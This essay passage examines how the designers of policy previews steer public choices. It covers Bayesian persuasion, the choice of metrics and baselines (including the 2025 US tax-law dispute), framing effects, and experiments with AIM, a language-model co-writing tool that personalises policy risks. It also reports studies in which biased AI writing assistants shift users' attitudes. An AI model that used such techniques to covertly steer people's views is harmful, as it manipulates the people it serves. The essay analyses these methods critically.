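*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that the agency could gain even if residents made none of these errors, were perfectly rational and knew its selection rule.

"Bayesian Persuasion" (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge starts with a 30% belief in guilt and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides what to investigate and must report the result honestly. The investigation that gets him the most convictions always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and does so in three out of seven cases when the defendant is innocent. It therefore points to guilt 60% of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7), and half of those defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60%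 of defendants even though she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

The port agency can use the same method. Suppose it wants plan A, and residents will accept A only if the chance of a bust is at most 20%. They know the chance is 30%, so they vote against the plan. The agency then finds a way to tell whether plan A would lead to a boom or a bust. If it always reported what it found, residents would accept the plan 70% of the time.

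A vaguer test wins more votes. The agency designs one that returns "safe" in every boom world and in a share x of bust worlds, and announces this publicly. It wants x to be as large as possible without pushing the chance of a bust, given a "safe" result, above 20%:

0.3x / (0.7 + 0.3x) = 0.2

The solution is x = 0.14 / 0.24, or about 58.3%. The test then returns "safe" 87.5% of the time (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.583). Residents vote for plan A each time it does, and in 17.5% of all cases they vote for it and get a bust. The agency could do the same with simulated runs by showing residents a boom whenever the result is "safe" and a bust whenever it is "unsafe".

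Residents' beliefs are accurate after either result. After a "safe" result, which comes up in 87.5% of cases, they put the chance of a bust at 20%. After an "unsafe" result, which comes up in the other 12.5%, they know that a bust is coming. The average of these beliefs is 0.875 × 20% + 0.125 × 100% = 30%, the same as their starting belief. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that, when people reason rationally, the sender can produce any spread of beliefs that averages out to the starting one, but no other.

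The agency gains because residents accept plan A as long as its risk seems no higher than a threshold. Raising their estimate of the risk from 30% to 100% does the agency no harm, since they would have rejected the plan anyway, and good news only has to bring the estimate down to the threshold. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender can always gain when the audience would not otherwise do what the sender wants and a slight change in its beliefs would not alter its choice. Residents get no benefit from the test because a "safe" result leaves them at the limit of the risk they will accept, where by their own standards they do no better than if they had rejected the plan without a test. A full report would have let them accept the plan when it would lead to a boom and reject it when it would lead to a bust.

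The argument depends on the agency being unable to change or hide a result after seeing it. If it could, it would announce "safe" every time, and rational residents would ignore it. The agency therefore does better by publicly committing to a selection rule. Requiring it to publish the rule would help residents interpret a preview correctly, but the agency would still choose the rule.

Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Persuading voters*, analysed a politician who designs a public experiment before a vote. When voters want different things and a simple majority decides, she can design the experiment so that different results win over different coalitions. A majority of voters may then end up strictly worse off than if they had no information, even though the information is accurate.

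An invented case has the same structure. Suppose plan A will take 3 points from each member of one of the port region's three equal groups (merchants, dockworkers and young people) and give everyone else 1 point. Nobody knows which group will lose, and each is equally likely to. Everyone expects an average loss of a third of a point ((1 + 1 − 3) / 3), so all three groups would vote against the plan. The agency now publishes an accurate simulation that identifies the losing group. The other two groups are then sure to gain, and they outvote the losers. Before the simulation, every resident could have foreseen that publishing it would pass the plan and leave her worse off on average. If the vote had to be unanimous, the losers could block the plan. Alonso and Câmara give conditions under which a majority of voters would prefer to require a supermajority or unanimity.

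Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, turned Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory into a test for AI systems. One language model, the sender, argued for a contested claim, and a small model, the receiver, gave its position on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". Across 475 cases, the best of seven senders, DeepSeek-R1, moved the receiver by an average of 0.23 points with one message and 1.27 over three rounds. GPT-4o moved it by 0.06 and 0.62. Cheng and You also trained a much smaller sender by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for shifting the receiver, and the shift it produced over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38.

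This is weak evidence about how a selector could influence the public. The senders wrote free-form arguments and did not commit in advance to a rule for what they would disclose, which is central to the theory. The receiver was also a small model, and the 45 human participants only reviewed transcripts and assessed its decisions. When Cheng and You replaced it with another small model, Mistral-7B, a single message from DeepSeek-R1 moved the new receiver by 1.48 points, more than six times as far as the original. Because the results depend so heavily on the receiver, it is hard to guess how far a person would move.

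### A high-end scenario labelled "business as usual"

A selection rule also needs an accurate name. Climate researchers have argued for years about RCP8.5, the highest of four "representative concentration pathways" for greenhouse gases that modellers used as common inputs to their simulations. Many studies called it "business as usual", which most readers would take to mean what happens if nobody changes course. Critics object that it assumes enormous growth in coal use this century, which now looks very unlikely, so runs based on it should be described as close to the worst case. Its defenders have replied that actual emissions stayed close to it for years, that the climate may respond more strongly than it does in models, and that planners need to see the high end of the range.

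Much of the dispute over RCP8.5 is about the label "business as usual," and people can settle that part without changing any simulations. An engineer deciding how high to build a sea wall has good reason to look at RCP8.5 runs, whatever they are called. But an economist who takes the label literally and measures a climate policy's benefits against those runs will credit the policy with preventing damage that probably would not have happened.

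## Choosing the metrics, time horizon and baseline

An agency could avoid the problems of picking runs by counting all of them. Plan A would still have a higher average income than Plan B (125 against 109), but a lower income for the poorest tenth (44 against 52) and lower employment (52% against 68%). The agency could therefore make either plan look better by choosing which of these metrics to report in its leaflet.

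Residents may reasonably assume that the agency printed a figure because it matters. They are less likely to wonder what the agency didn't measure. The port simulator doesn't measure how dangerous the remaining jobs are, how much noise the neighbours live with, or whether families who have worked on the docks for generations stay in the region. Any of these could decide a resident's vote if she thought of it, but she may not. *Translated Attributes as Choice Architecture* (Ungemach, Camilleri and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research in which, without help, people often forgot objectives that they themselves considered valuable.

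The political scientist William Riker used the word "heresthetic" for the art of winning by changing what a dispute is about. Suppose most residents favour plan A over plan B because they are thinking about income, and A would make the region richer. A's opponents probably can't persuade them otherwise, but they can bring up jobs, where B does better. Residents who care more about employment than income will then switch to B without changing how much they value either. An agency that wants A can prevent this by leaving employment off the leaflet.

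### Why some attributes stand out

Even when the leaflet shows all three metrics, residents may not give them equal attention. In a theory by Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer, people give too much weight to the attribute on which an option stands out most from the alternatives. One simple measure of this is |x − m| / (x + m), where x is the option's value on that attribute and m is the average across the options.

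For plan A's average income, x is 125 and m is 117, so the measure is 8/242, or about 3%. It is about 4% for the income of the poorest tenth and 7% for employment. If the theory is right, residents will pay most attention to employment, which favours plan B. But if average income is 100 today and the agency prints the increase instead of the level, plan A's figure becomes 25, the average of the two plans becomes 17, and the measure rises to 19%, so income stands out most even though neither plan has changed.

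People also need to be able to tell whether a value is good or bad. The psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries that looked new and one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more if it was the one that looked new, while people who saw both offered more for the one with more entries. A torn cover is an obvious defect, but few people know how many entries a music dictionary should have.

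A resident who gets a leaflet about plan B alone is in a similar position. She may know the region's present employment rate from the news, so she can tell whether 68% is an improvement. But she probably doesn't know whether 52 is a good income for the poorest tenth. Printing both plans side by side, or adding today's figures, would help her judge the income figure.

Which attributes appear as numbers also influences people's choices. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios et al., 2024) reports 21 experiments with more than 23,000 participants. In one, people chose between a cheaper hotel and a better-rated one. The better-rated hotel was chosen by 51.6% of people when ratings appeared as numbers and prices as rows of cash symbols, and by 33.0% when prices appeared as numbers and ratings as stars.

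The rows of symbols might have been vaguer than the numbers, so the researchers also tested verbal descriptions with exact numerical equivalents. Participants had to promote one of two software engineers. One was more likely to advance, and the other was more likely to stay with the company. The instructions gave the percentage for each phrase, such as 95% for "almost certain".

| Attributes shown as numbers | Chose the engineer more likely to advance |
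|---|---|
| Chance of advancing only | 44.2% |
| Chance of staying only | 21.8% |
| Both | 27.9% |
| Neither | 32.7% |

The gap between the last two rows was not significant (p = 0.104). So the distortion came from mixing formats, and whoever chooses the metrics can avoid it by presenting them all in the same format.

Chang and colleagues think that people rely on numbers because numbers are easier to compare. The effect shrank when the numbers were awkward (51/68 instead of 75/100) and among people who felt less comfortable with numbers. They also tested whether people take a number as a sign that an attribute matters. In a choice between restaurants, about three quarters of participants said cost mattered more than travel time, whichever of the two appeared as a number. So asking residents which metrics they consider important would not reveal this influence.

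Selectors can't always put everything in the same form, because some goods are hard to measure. Chicago Booth, the business school, gives the example of a patient with terminal cancer who must weigh life expectancy, which doctors can estimate in months, against quality of life, which is harder to quantify. Chang and colleagues suggest that whoever presents such a choice should try to stress the size of what they can't quantify.

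### One attribute in several units

The choice of unit can mislead people even when the attribute is easy to measure. Richard Larrick and Jack Soll showed that people misjudge fuel savings when they see efficiency in miles per gallon. Over 100 miles, replacing a car that does 10 miles per gallon with one that does 20 saves 5 gallons (10 − 5), while going from 25 to 50 saves only 2 (4 − 2), yet the second change looks like the bigger improvement. Larrick and Soll recommended showing gallons per distance, which is proportional to the fuel people use.

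A selector can also show the same attribute several times. Ungemach, Larrick and colleagues asked 341 Americans online to choose one car from each of nine pairs. In each pair, one car was cheaper to buy and the other used less fuel. Some participants saw only one measure of fuel economy, either the annual fuel cost or a greenhouse gas rating from 1 to 10. Others saw the fuel cost with either the greenhouse rating or gallons per 100 miles. The measures were so closely related that people could have worked out most of the second from the first.

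Over three experiments, Ungemach and colleagues found that extra measures could make people more likely to choose the option that matched their own objectives. A greenhouse rating, for example, moved people who cared about the environment towards the more efficient car. They call the rating a "signpost", which reminds people of something they value and shows them which option serves it. They distinguish this from counting, where people pick whichever option wins on more attributes, and concede that steering people through counting is potentially a "trick".

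The port agency could use either method. A column for the income of the poorest tenth might remind a resident that she cares about poverty. Columns for average income, tax revenue and exports would probably rise and fall together, making one advantage of plan A look like three. The agency could defend each column as useful information.

### Time horizons and discount rates

The cars in the same experiment also show the effect of the time horizon. In one pair, the first car cost $29,999 plus $3,964 a year for fuel, and the second cost $33,699 plus $2,775 a year. The researchers asked participants to assume they would keep the car for five years. Over that period, the first car costs about $2,200 more in total, but over three years it costs $133 less. A preview that compared total costs could favor either car, depending on how many years it covered.

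Another problem with the port simulator is that it records its figures only at the end of each run. If dockworkers spent ten years without work and then found new jobs, those ten years would not appear in the employment figure. A selector could include them by reporting average employment over the whole period, which would treat a year of work as equally valuable whenever it came.

Economists usually treat later benefits as worth less than earlier ones, dividing a benefit that arrives in t years by (1 + r)^t, where r is the discount rate. At 1% a year, a benefit of 100 in fifty years is worth about 61 today. At 5% it is worth about 9, but someone who reads only that final figure can't tell that discounting has removed more than 90% of the benefit.

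In a separate example, plan A brings a single benefit of 100 in ten years and plan B brings one of 250 in forty years. At a discount rate of 1%, A is worth 91 today and B is worth 168. At 5%, A is worth 61 and B is worth 36. The two are worth the same at about 3.1%. If the preview ends after thirty years, B has no value in it, whatever the discount rate.

There are good reasons to discount. Money that people have now can earn a return, and people in fifty years will probably be richer, so an extra unit of income will benefit them less. A standard formula for the discount rate, which goes back to the mathematician Frank Ramsey, is r = δ + ηg. Here g is the growth rate of consumption, η is how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and δ is a penalty applied to benefits only because they come later. Ramsey thought such a penalty was ethically indefensible. Nicholas Stern's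 2006 review of the economics of climate change for the British government set δ at 0.1%, η at 1 and g at 1.3%, which gives 1.4%. The economist William Nordhaus, who wanted the rate to match the returns investors get, used a rate several times higher, and much of their disagreement about how fast to cut emissions came from this difference. Choosing a rate partly means deciding how much future people count, so an agency that leaves it to the simulator's default settings has made a moral choice without telling residents.

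### Baselines

Residents who read that plan A "adds 25" to average income need to know what it adds 25 to. With invented figures for three possible baselines, the same two plans look like this:

| Baseline | Average income in the baseline | Change under plan A | Change under plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The port today | 100 | +25 | +9 |
| A rival automates first | 80 | +45 | +29 |
| Growth continues without either plan | 120 | +5 | −11 |

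Plan A is 16 ahead under every baseline, so a resident who only wants to compare the two plans can ignore the baseline. But people tend to react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size, and plan B becomes a loss under the third baseline. The baseline matters even more when people are deciding whether to adopt a plan at all. An American dispute over the cost of a tax law shows how much the baseline can matter.

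### The cost of the 2025 tax law

In 2017, Congress passed tax cuts and scheduled many of them to expire at the end of 2025. The law that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025, usually called the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, extended them, added new tax cuts and reduced spending on programmes such as Medicaid. The Congressional Budget Office (2025), which calculates the cost of legislation for Congress, estimated that the law would increase deficits by $3.4 trillion between 2025 and 2034, compared with a "current law" baseline in which the 2017 tax cuts expire on schedule.

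A "current policy" baseline assumes instead that the tax cuts continue. Lindsey Graham, the Republican chairman of the Senate Budget Committee, adopted one for the Senate's version of the bill. Using that baseline, the Congressional Budget Office (2025) assumed that 26 provisions of the 2017 law had already been extended, and found that the bill would reduce deficits by $508 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Tax Bill Would Add $3.3 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says* (2025) reported that the same bill would add nearly $3.3 trillion when measured against current law. Nearly all of the $3.8 trillion gap is the cost of those extensions, which only the current-law estimate includes.

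The White House Office of Management and Budget's *2025 Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act Annual Report* (2026) puts the final law's savings at $1.4 trillion between 2025 and 2035 on a current-policy baseline. It lists $5.8 trillion of "tax relief" on a separate line. Subtracting the savings from the tax relief gives a cost of about $4.4 trillion on the baseline that the Pay-As-You-Go Act requires.

| Bill and estimator | Period | Effect on deficits against current law | Effect on deficits against current policy |
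|---|---|---|---|
| Senate bill, Congressional Budget Office | 2025–34 | Nearly $3.3 trillion higher | $0.5 trillion lower |
| Final law, Office of Management and Budget | 2025–35 | About $4.4 trillion higher | $1.4 trillion lower |

The choice of baseline affected what the Senate could pass. The bill went through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority. Under the Byrd Rule, such a bill can't add to deficits beyond the ten-year budget window. The Hill's *Democrats fail to overturn ruling that tax cuts in GOP megabill don’t* explains that the bill would have broken this rule on a current-law baseline, and Republicans would have had to rewrite large parts of it.

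In the debate (Congressional Record, 2025), the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, accused Republicans of "fake math" and of hiding the bill's true cost. Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the Budget Committee, called the new baseline "phony" and said that nobody had ever used one like it in reconciliation. The Republican leader, John Thune, replied that the bill mostly kept taxes where they were and prevented an increase of more than $4 trillion. He pointed out that Barack Obama's administration had argued for a current-policy baseline in 2012, when an earlier set of tax cuts was about to expire. Merkley answered that the official estimate of the 2012 bill had used current law. Mike Crapo, the Republican chairman of the Finance Committee, objected that the current-law baseline treats a decision not to raise taxes as an increase in the deficit.

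The presiding officer ruled that the Senate had to rely on the Budget Committee for the estimates. Senators upheld the rulings in two votes, each 53 to 47. Graham insisted that he was using authority the budget resolution had given him. In effect, a supporter of the bill decided what the Senate would compare it with.

Some Republicans disagreed with the method. *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1* (Schweikert, 2025), from a Republican House member, would have required current-law estimates for the tax part of the bill.

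Crapo's argument has some merit. Most families compare their tax bill with last year's, and the usual baseline already assumes that some large spending programmes will continue after their legal authority expires. Treating tax cuts the same way would be consistent. But the expiry dates on the 2017 tax cuts lowered their official cost, because the estimate included nothing for the years after they ended. If Congress then treats the extension as free, those years never appear in the cost of either law. A legislature could make any tax cut look cheap this way, by passing it for a few years and then renewing it.

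Federal debt ends up the same under either baseline. The American Action Forum, a conservative-leaning policy institute, reports a Congressional Budget Office projection that debt under the law will reach 127% of GDP by the end of fiscal year 2034. A preview could show that level next to the level without the extensions and let readers decide which comparison matters. Its designers would still have to choose what to count, since the Forum puts the law's cost at $4.1 trillion with interest, and $5 trillion if Congress makes the temporary provisions permanent.

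### Composite scores and dashboards

One response to these problems is to combine several metrics in a composite score so that no single one decides the result, but the choice of weights can then decide it. Suppose the agency adds up the port's three metrics, giving average income a weight of w and splitting the rest equally between the poorest tenth and employment. Plan A leads by 16 on average income and trails by 8 and 16 on the other two, an average of 12. It wins if 16w is greater than 12(1 − w), which happens when average income gets more than about 43% of the weight.

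Adding percentages of employment to units of income is crude, so the agency might first rescale each metric so that the better plan scores 100. Plan B then scores 87 on average income, and plan A scores 85 for the poorest tenth and 76 on employment. Plan A now wins only if average income gets more than 60% of the weight. If the agency gives average income half the weight, rescaling changes the winner from A to B, and few residents would suspect that it affected the result.

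Equal weights aren't neutral either, because the weight each goal gets depends on how many metrics the agency includes for it. A score that gave equal weight to average income, tax revenue, exports, the poorest tenth and employment would in effect give 60% to prosperity, because the first three all measure it. That would be enough to make plan A competitive again.

A dashboard avoids explicit weights by showing the metrics side by side and letting each resident decide how much each one matters. It would be the fairer choice for the port, where three figures for two plans fit on a page. But someone still has to choose the metrics, their units and the baseline, and a resident facing thirty metrics may simply count which plan does better on more of them. The agency could let residents adjust the weights, although many would probably leave them at the starting values.

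The agency could also print the point at which the answer changes: "Plan A scores higher if average income gets more than 43% of the weight." A resident could then decide whether she cares that much about average income without choosing an exact weight. The agency could do the same for the discount rate (3.1% in the example above). This would not help with a good that nobody measured, so it also matters who may add a metric.

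## Wording, vividness and personalisation

Two leaflets could have the same plans, runs, metrics and baseline and still lead residents to different choices because their writers describe the figures differently. The writer can describe what a plan saves or what it loses, tell events in stages or all at once, and follow one family or the whole region. Software can now also write a story in which the reader is the main character.

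### Gains, losses and stages

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, used a short classroom questionnaire to ask 152 students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most of the students (72%) chose to save 200 for certain. Another 155 students read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain outcome.

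Tversky and Kahneman explain this with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional unit counts for less. As a rough approximation of their curve, suppose the weight of a gain or loss is its square root. Saving 200 people for certain then has a weight of 14.1, and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 has a weight of 8.2 (24.5 / 3), so people would choose the certain option. When the same outcomes are described as losses, 400 certain deaths have a weight of 20, and a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths has a weight of 16.3, so people would choose the gamble. The full theory also makes losses steeper than gains and adjusts the probabilities, but the curve alone is enough to reverse this choice.

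Critics have pointed out that "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, so some readers may take it to mean at least 200. Researchers who repeated the experiment with much larger samples found a smaller shift in the same direction. An agency could avoid the ambiguity by printing both numbers.

Changing one word can change how people judge the same difference between two options. Tversky and Kahneman recount the economist Richard Thaler's example of a proposal to pass the cost of credit-card payments on to shoppers. The card industry wanted the price difference called a cash discount rather than a credit-card surcharge, because shoppers mind paying a surcharge more than they mind missing a discount. Similarly, a port agency can describe a 16-point gap in residents' average income as a loss under plan B if it wants plan A, or as a gain under plan A if it wants plan B.

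The order in which a preview presents events can also matter. Tversky and Kahneman described a two-stage game to 85 people. The game had a 75% chance of ending at the first stage with no prize. Players who reached the second stage would receive either a certain $30 or an 80% chance of $45, and they had to choose between these before the game began. In this group, 74% chose the certain $30. Another 81 people saw the same odds in one step, as a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $45, and only 42% chose the $30. The two stages made the $30 feel certain, although players had only a 25% chance of getting it.

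Suppose plan A came with a promise of a job for every dockworker if the port booms. A story that opened in the boom years would make those jobs feel guaranteed, although 300 of the agency's 1,000 runs end in a bust. (Tversky and Kahneman did not test whether it matters which of two futures people see first.)

Showing people every version may not solve the problem. When another 205 people answered both forms of the game and a related question, fewer than half made the same choice in both forms. Tversky and Kahneman think people would like their preferences not to depend on the wording, but often can't tell which of two conflicting preferences to give up. They call choosing the wording "an ethically significant act" when it also influences how people experience the result.

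### One person's story or the whole pattern

A preview can follow a single crane operator who loses her job or describe what happens to employment across the region. The political scientist Shanto Iyengar called news stories about particular people and events "episodic" and stories about the wider background "thematic". The FrameWorks Institute's *Episodic vs. Thematic Stories* (2017) compares them to telephoto and wide-angle lenses.

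The crane operator's story may make readers ask why she didn't retrain, when a chart of regional employment would have made them question plan A. Iyengar (1996) argues in *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues* that television's reliance on episodic stories leads viewers to blame private individuals, more than governments, for problems such as poverty and terrorism. Iyengar (1987) had already found, in *Television News and Citizens' Explanations of National Affairs*, that the way television news framed an issue influenced how people explained it, and that their explanations affected how they rated the president.

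Iyengar studied American television news, which often leaves out the causes of what it shows. A preview, by contrast, can state that the plan caused the job loss. It can also put the reader in the crane operator's place, and readers are less likely to blame themselves than to blame someone else.

### How the As-If Machine works

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a web application, AIM, that does this. People use it to write a story, with help from a language model, about a policy risk that happens to them. AIM resembles the talking older selves in the experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, except that the participant writes much of the text.

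A participant starts by filling in a form. In an experiment about an attack on satellites, she gave her state, the service she relied on most in a normal day, how much cash she would have if card payments failed, and whom she would most want to reach. Four agents, each a language model with its own instructions, then use her answers:

1. The Initializer writes an opening scene set in her life, which appears above the text box.
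2. The Predictor forecasts how the event would affect her.
3. The Storyteller combines the opening and the effects into a plot.
4. The Autocompleter reads her profile, the event, the plot and what she has written so far. When she pauses in the middle of a sentence, it suggests the next few words, which she can accept with the Tab key or ignore.

In early tests, the Autocompleter could complete "I was..." with a feeling the user didn't have. Users objected, so the researchers instructed it to leave thoughts and emotions to the writer. In the experiments, participants supplied most of the emotion and first-person perspective, while the system supplied physical detail and the structure of the scenario. The researchers also kept the policy argument out of the text so people would have less to argue against.

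Whoever sets up AIM for an audience (the deployer) controls all this through one plain-text configuration file, which contains the scenario, the questions on the form, the choice of models and the agents' instructions. The deployer also decides which generated text the participant sees and which the Autocompleter reads. In both experiments, participants saw only the opening, while the Autocompleter read the plot. Its suggestions could therefore steer a story towards events that the writer had not anticipated.

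The experiment files were specific. In the science funding file, the participant needs a specialist, but the first appointment is 14 months away and her symptoms get worse while she waits. The hospital has lost a federal training grant and now trains 12 new specialists a year instead of 20. The satellite file included an instruction for the agents to end with the disruption still going on and "no fix, no rescue, no hopeful pivot".

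Somebody at the port agency picks a run from an ensemble, but AIM has no ensemble. Its deployer decides the main outcome in advance, and the agents work out how it would affect a particular person. The Predictor forecasts what a 14-month wait would do to the participant, but it doesn't test whether cuts to science funding would cause such a wait.

### Two experiments

Ashkinaze and colleagues recruited American adults online, matched them to the population by age, sex and party, and randomly divided them into three groups. One group wrote a story with AIM for six or seven minutes. A second read an expert-written story, or vignette, on the same issue. The third used AIM to write about something unrelated, either meeting a celebrity or sounds turning into colours. The researchers preregistered both experiments, recording their hypotheses and main analyses in advance.

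The first experiment, in April 2026, had 1,007 participants and was about science funding. Its vignette described a girl whose cancer was cured by a new immunotherapy. The second, in August 2026, had 894 participants and was about satellite cybersecurity. Its vignette came from a NATO workshop and described daily life after an attack on satellites. Afterwards, participants rated how close the issue felt to their own lives and answered questions about policy.

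The table shows AIM's advantage over each other group in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Issue and outcome | Against the vignette | Against unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding: closeness | 0.36 (0.22 to 0.49) | 0.80 (0.66 to 0.94) |
| Science funding: policy attitudes | 0.16 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.10 (−0.05 to 0.24) |
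| Satellites: closeness | 0.38 (0.24 to 0.51) | 0.90 (0.74 to 1.05) |
| Satellites: policy attitudes | 0.54 (0.39 to 0.69) | 0.67 (0.52 to 0.82) |

The results for closeness are strong and nearly identical for the two issues. If answers follow a bell curve, an advantage of 0.36 means the average AIM participant felt closer to the issue than about 64% of the people who read the vignette.

The evidence that AIM changed attitudes to science funding is weak. Its advantage over unrelated writing was not significant, and its advantage over the vignette was barely significant. People who read the vignette ended up slightly less supportive of science than people who had written about celebrities or colours, though this difference was not significant. AIM may therefore have outperformed the vignette partly because the vignette didn't work. The comparison also can't separate the effect of personalisation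 from the effect of framing consequences as gains or losses, because the vignette described a cure while AIM participants wrote about a delay.

Readers rated the cure story's emotional effect at 4.57 on a seven-point scale, higher than the 4.02 AIM participants gave their own stories about a delayed appointment. A selector can therefore make an issue feel close without using a highly emotional story.

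AIM had a large effect on attitudes to satellite cybersecurity. On a 0–100 scale, AIM participants rated its personal importance at 83 on average, compared with 72 for those who read the vignette and 69 for those who wrote about something else. AIM participants were also more willing to spend money on it and to vote against politicians who would cut its funding. In this case the vignette described a disaster too, so the difference between gains and losses can't explain AIM's advantage.

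### Why people who knew less moved more

Before the task, participants rated their familiarity with the issue from 1 to 7. The researchers compared people who answered 1 or 2 with everyone else:

| Issue | Familiarity | Closeness: against vignette / unrelated writing | Attitudes: against vignette / unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | Low | 0.55 / 1.09 | 0.32 / 0.21 |
| Science funding | Higher | 0.16 / 0.52 | 0.00 / −0.01 |
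| Satellites | Low | 0.40 / 1.22 | 0.68 / 0.84 |
| Satellites | Higher | 0.37 / 0.62 | 0.47 / 0.53 |

Every effect was larger in the less familiar group, but in the satellite experiment the difference between the groups was statistically reliable only for the comparison between AIM and unrelated writing. Compared with the vignette, AIM made satellites feel closer by almost the same amount in both groups. People who know little about an issue may simply learn more from any account of it.

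Ashkinaze and colleagues think something similar explains why AIM changed attitudes to satellites more than attitudes to science funding. They suggest that many people had already made up their minds about science funding, so feeling close to the issue changed their attitudes less. In support, they found 493 American news stories over two years that mentioned "science funding" and only 17 that mentioned satellite or space cybersecurity. Among people who had not used AIM for the issue, political ideology explained 3.9% of the variation in attitudes to science funding and 0.7% of the variation in attitudes to satellites. But the researchers did not vary how settled people's views were, and the experiments also differed in their questions, scenarios and software.

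If they are right, a vivid preview will have the most influence on new issues, where few people have settled views and few other sources exist to correct the preview. A plan to automate a port would often be such an issue. People who turn to a preview because they are unsure what they want may also be the most influenced by how it is told.

### Complaints about the stories

When asked what had worked and what hadn't, AIM participants mentioned the 14-month wait in both sets of answers. In the science experiment, participants credited specifics of the scenario such as the wait in 29% of the 193 substantive answers about what worked, and called it unrealistic in 22% of the 133 substantive complaints. Precise details help people picture a future but also give them something to reject. With satellites, 29 of 78 substantive complaints were about plausibility. One participant found the story "a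 bit too doomsday to be believable".

Complaints of implausibility were more common with satellites, where attitudes also moved more, so the complaints did not stop AIM from working on the group as a whole. The researchers did not report whether the people who complained changed their minds.

Some complaints bear on the deployer's power. In the science experiment, about a fifth of the complaints were that the suggestions stuck too closely to the scenario, and one participant had wanted to look for a way to solve the problem. About a third were that the system added things the writer didn't intend. In the satellite experiment, two people said the system invented personal details, such as a phone call to an aunt who had died.

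Others found that the personal story had displaced the policy. In the science experiment, 13% of complaints came from people who had focused on their own predicament instead of science funding. In the satellite experiment, 17% of complaints were about the story showing disruption without explaining how an attack caused it or how policy could prevent one. Iyengar's work on episodic news gives reason to expect this.

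### Does personalisation do the work?

Ashkinaze and colleagues tested AIM as a whole, so they can't tell how much of its effect came from the personal details, the opening scene or the act of writing. They also didn't give anyone the same story with a stranger as the main character, a comparison that would have isolated the effect of making the story about the participant.

Other evidence on personalisation is mixed. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared generic charity appeals with appeals personalised for the reader and appeals personalised for somebody else. Appeals personalised for the reader raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in the other. Appeals personalised for somebody else did worse than both other kinds in each study. A preview that gets the reader's life wrong, as AIM did with the aunt, may therefore do worse than one that doesn't mention it.

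In the AIM experiments, Ashkinaze and colleagues measured closeness and attitudes immediately after the task, so they don't know whether the effects would last until a vote some weeks later. They also used only one vignette for each issue, and a better one might have narrowed the gap. Both scenarios were about bad futures, and neither described what the government might have done with the money if it had not spent it on science or satellites. In the port example, this would be like letting residents live through a bust under plan A without ever showing them plan B.

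### Whether co-writing protects people

Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use AIM to make a real or invented risk feel personal to a chosen audience. But they argue that AIM probably poses less risk than AI-written content that people only read, because AIM's users write their own stories and decide whether to accept each suggestion. They also told participants the general scenario beforehand. They contrast this with *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), in which 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some with a writing assistant that the researchers had secretly set to favour one side. The assistant shifted both what those people wrote and the opinions they gave in a later survey.

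Ashkinaze and colleagues concede that a deployer could skip the disclosure, and would still control the scenario and how strongly the agents steer. They conclude that active writing reduces the risk of manipulation but does not eliminate it.

Their results give some reason to doubt that it reduces the risk much. Participants accepted only 4,068 of 23,496 suggestions, about 17%, but those who accepted more of the AI's text did not differ in closeness or attitudes from those who accepted less. Someone who rejected every suggestion would still have started from the deployer's opening scene. People's sense of control over the story was also unrelated to their attitudes afterwards.

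Writing may even make the influence stronger. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public issues while an assistant offered biased suggestions. Their attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the suggestions had a stronger effect than giving people ready-made arguments. The researchers attribute this to people in effect writing the biased view themselves, which can change what they believe. If so, users' own writing, which Ashkinaze and colleagues count as a safeguard, is part of what makes the method persuasive.

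Disclosure may not help much either. Williams-Ceci and her colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias, before or after they wrote, and their attitudes shifted anyway. AIM's participants knew the general scenario in advance, but that told them less than a warning that someone had chosen the ending would have.

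## Who makes these choices and how much influence they gain

AIM's deployer decided how each story would end, but the words came from language models that other people had built and trained on text written by still others. If the port agency uses such models, its preview will also depend on model builders and writers who have never heard of the port.

### States and publishers

Language models learn from large collections of text, called training data, and governments control some of that text. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found that models give more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less media freedom. This correlation can't show that state media are the cause, because such countries differ from freer ones in many other ways, so the researchers studied China in detail. According to *The World as Viewed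 by 136 Countries* (2026), they found state-coordinated Chinese media in training data and showed that training a model further on this material made it more favourable to the Chinese government. Commercial models also described China's institutions and leaders more positively when asked in Chinese than when asked the same questions in English.

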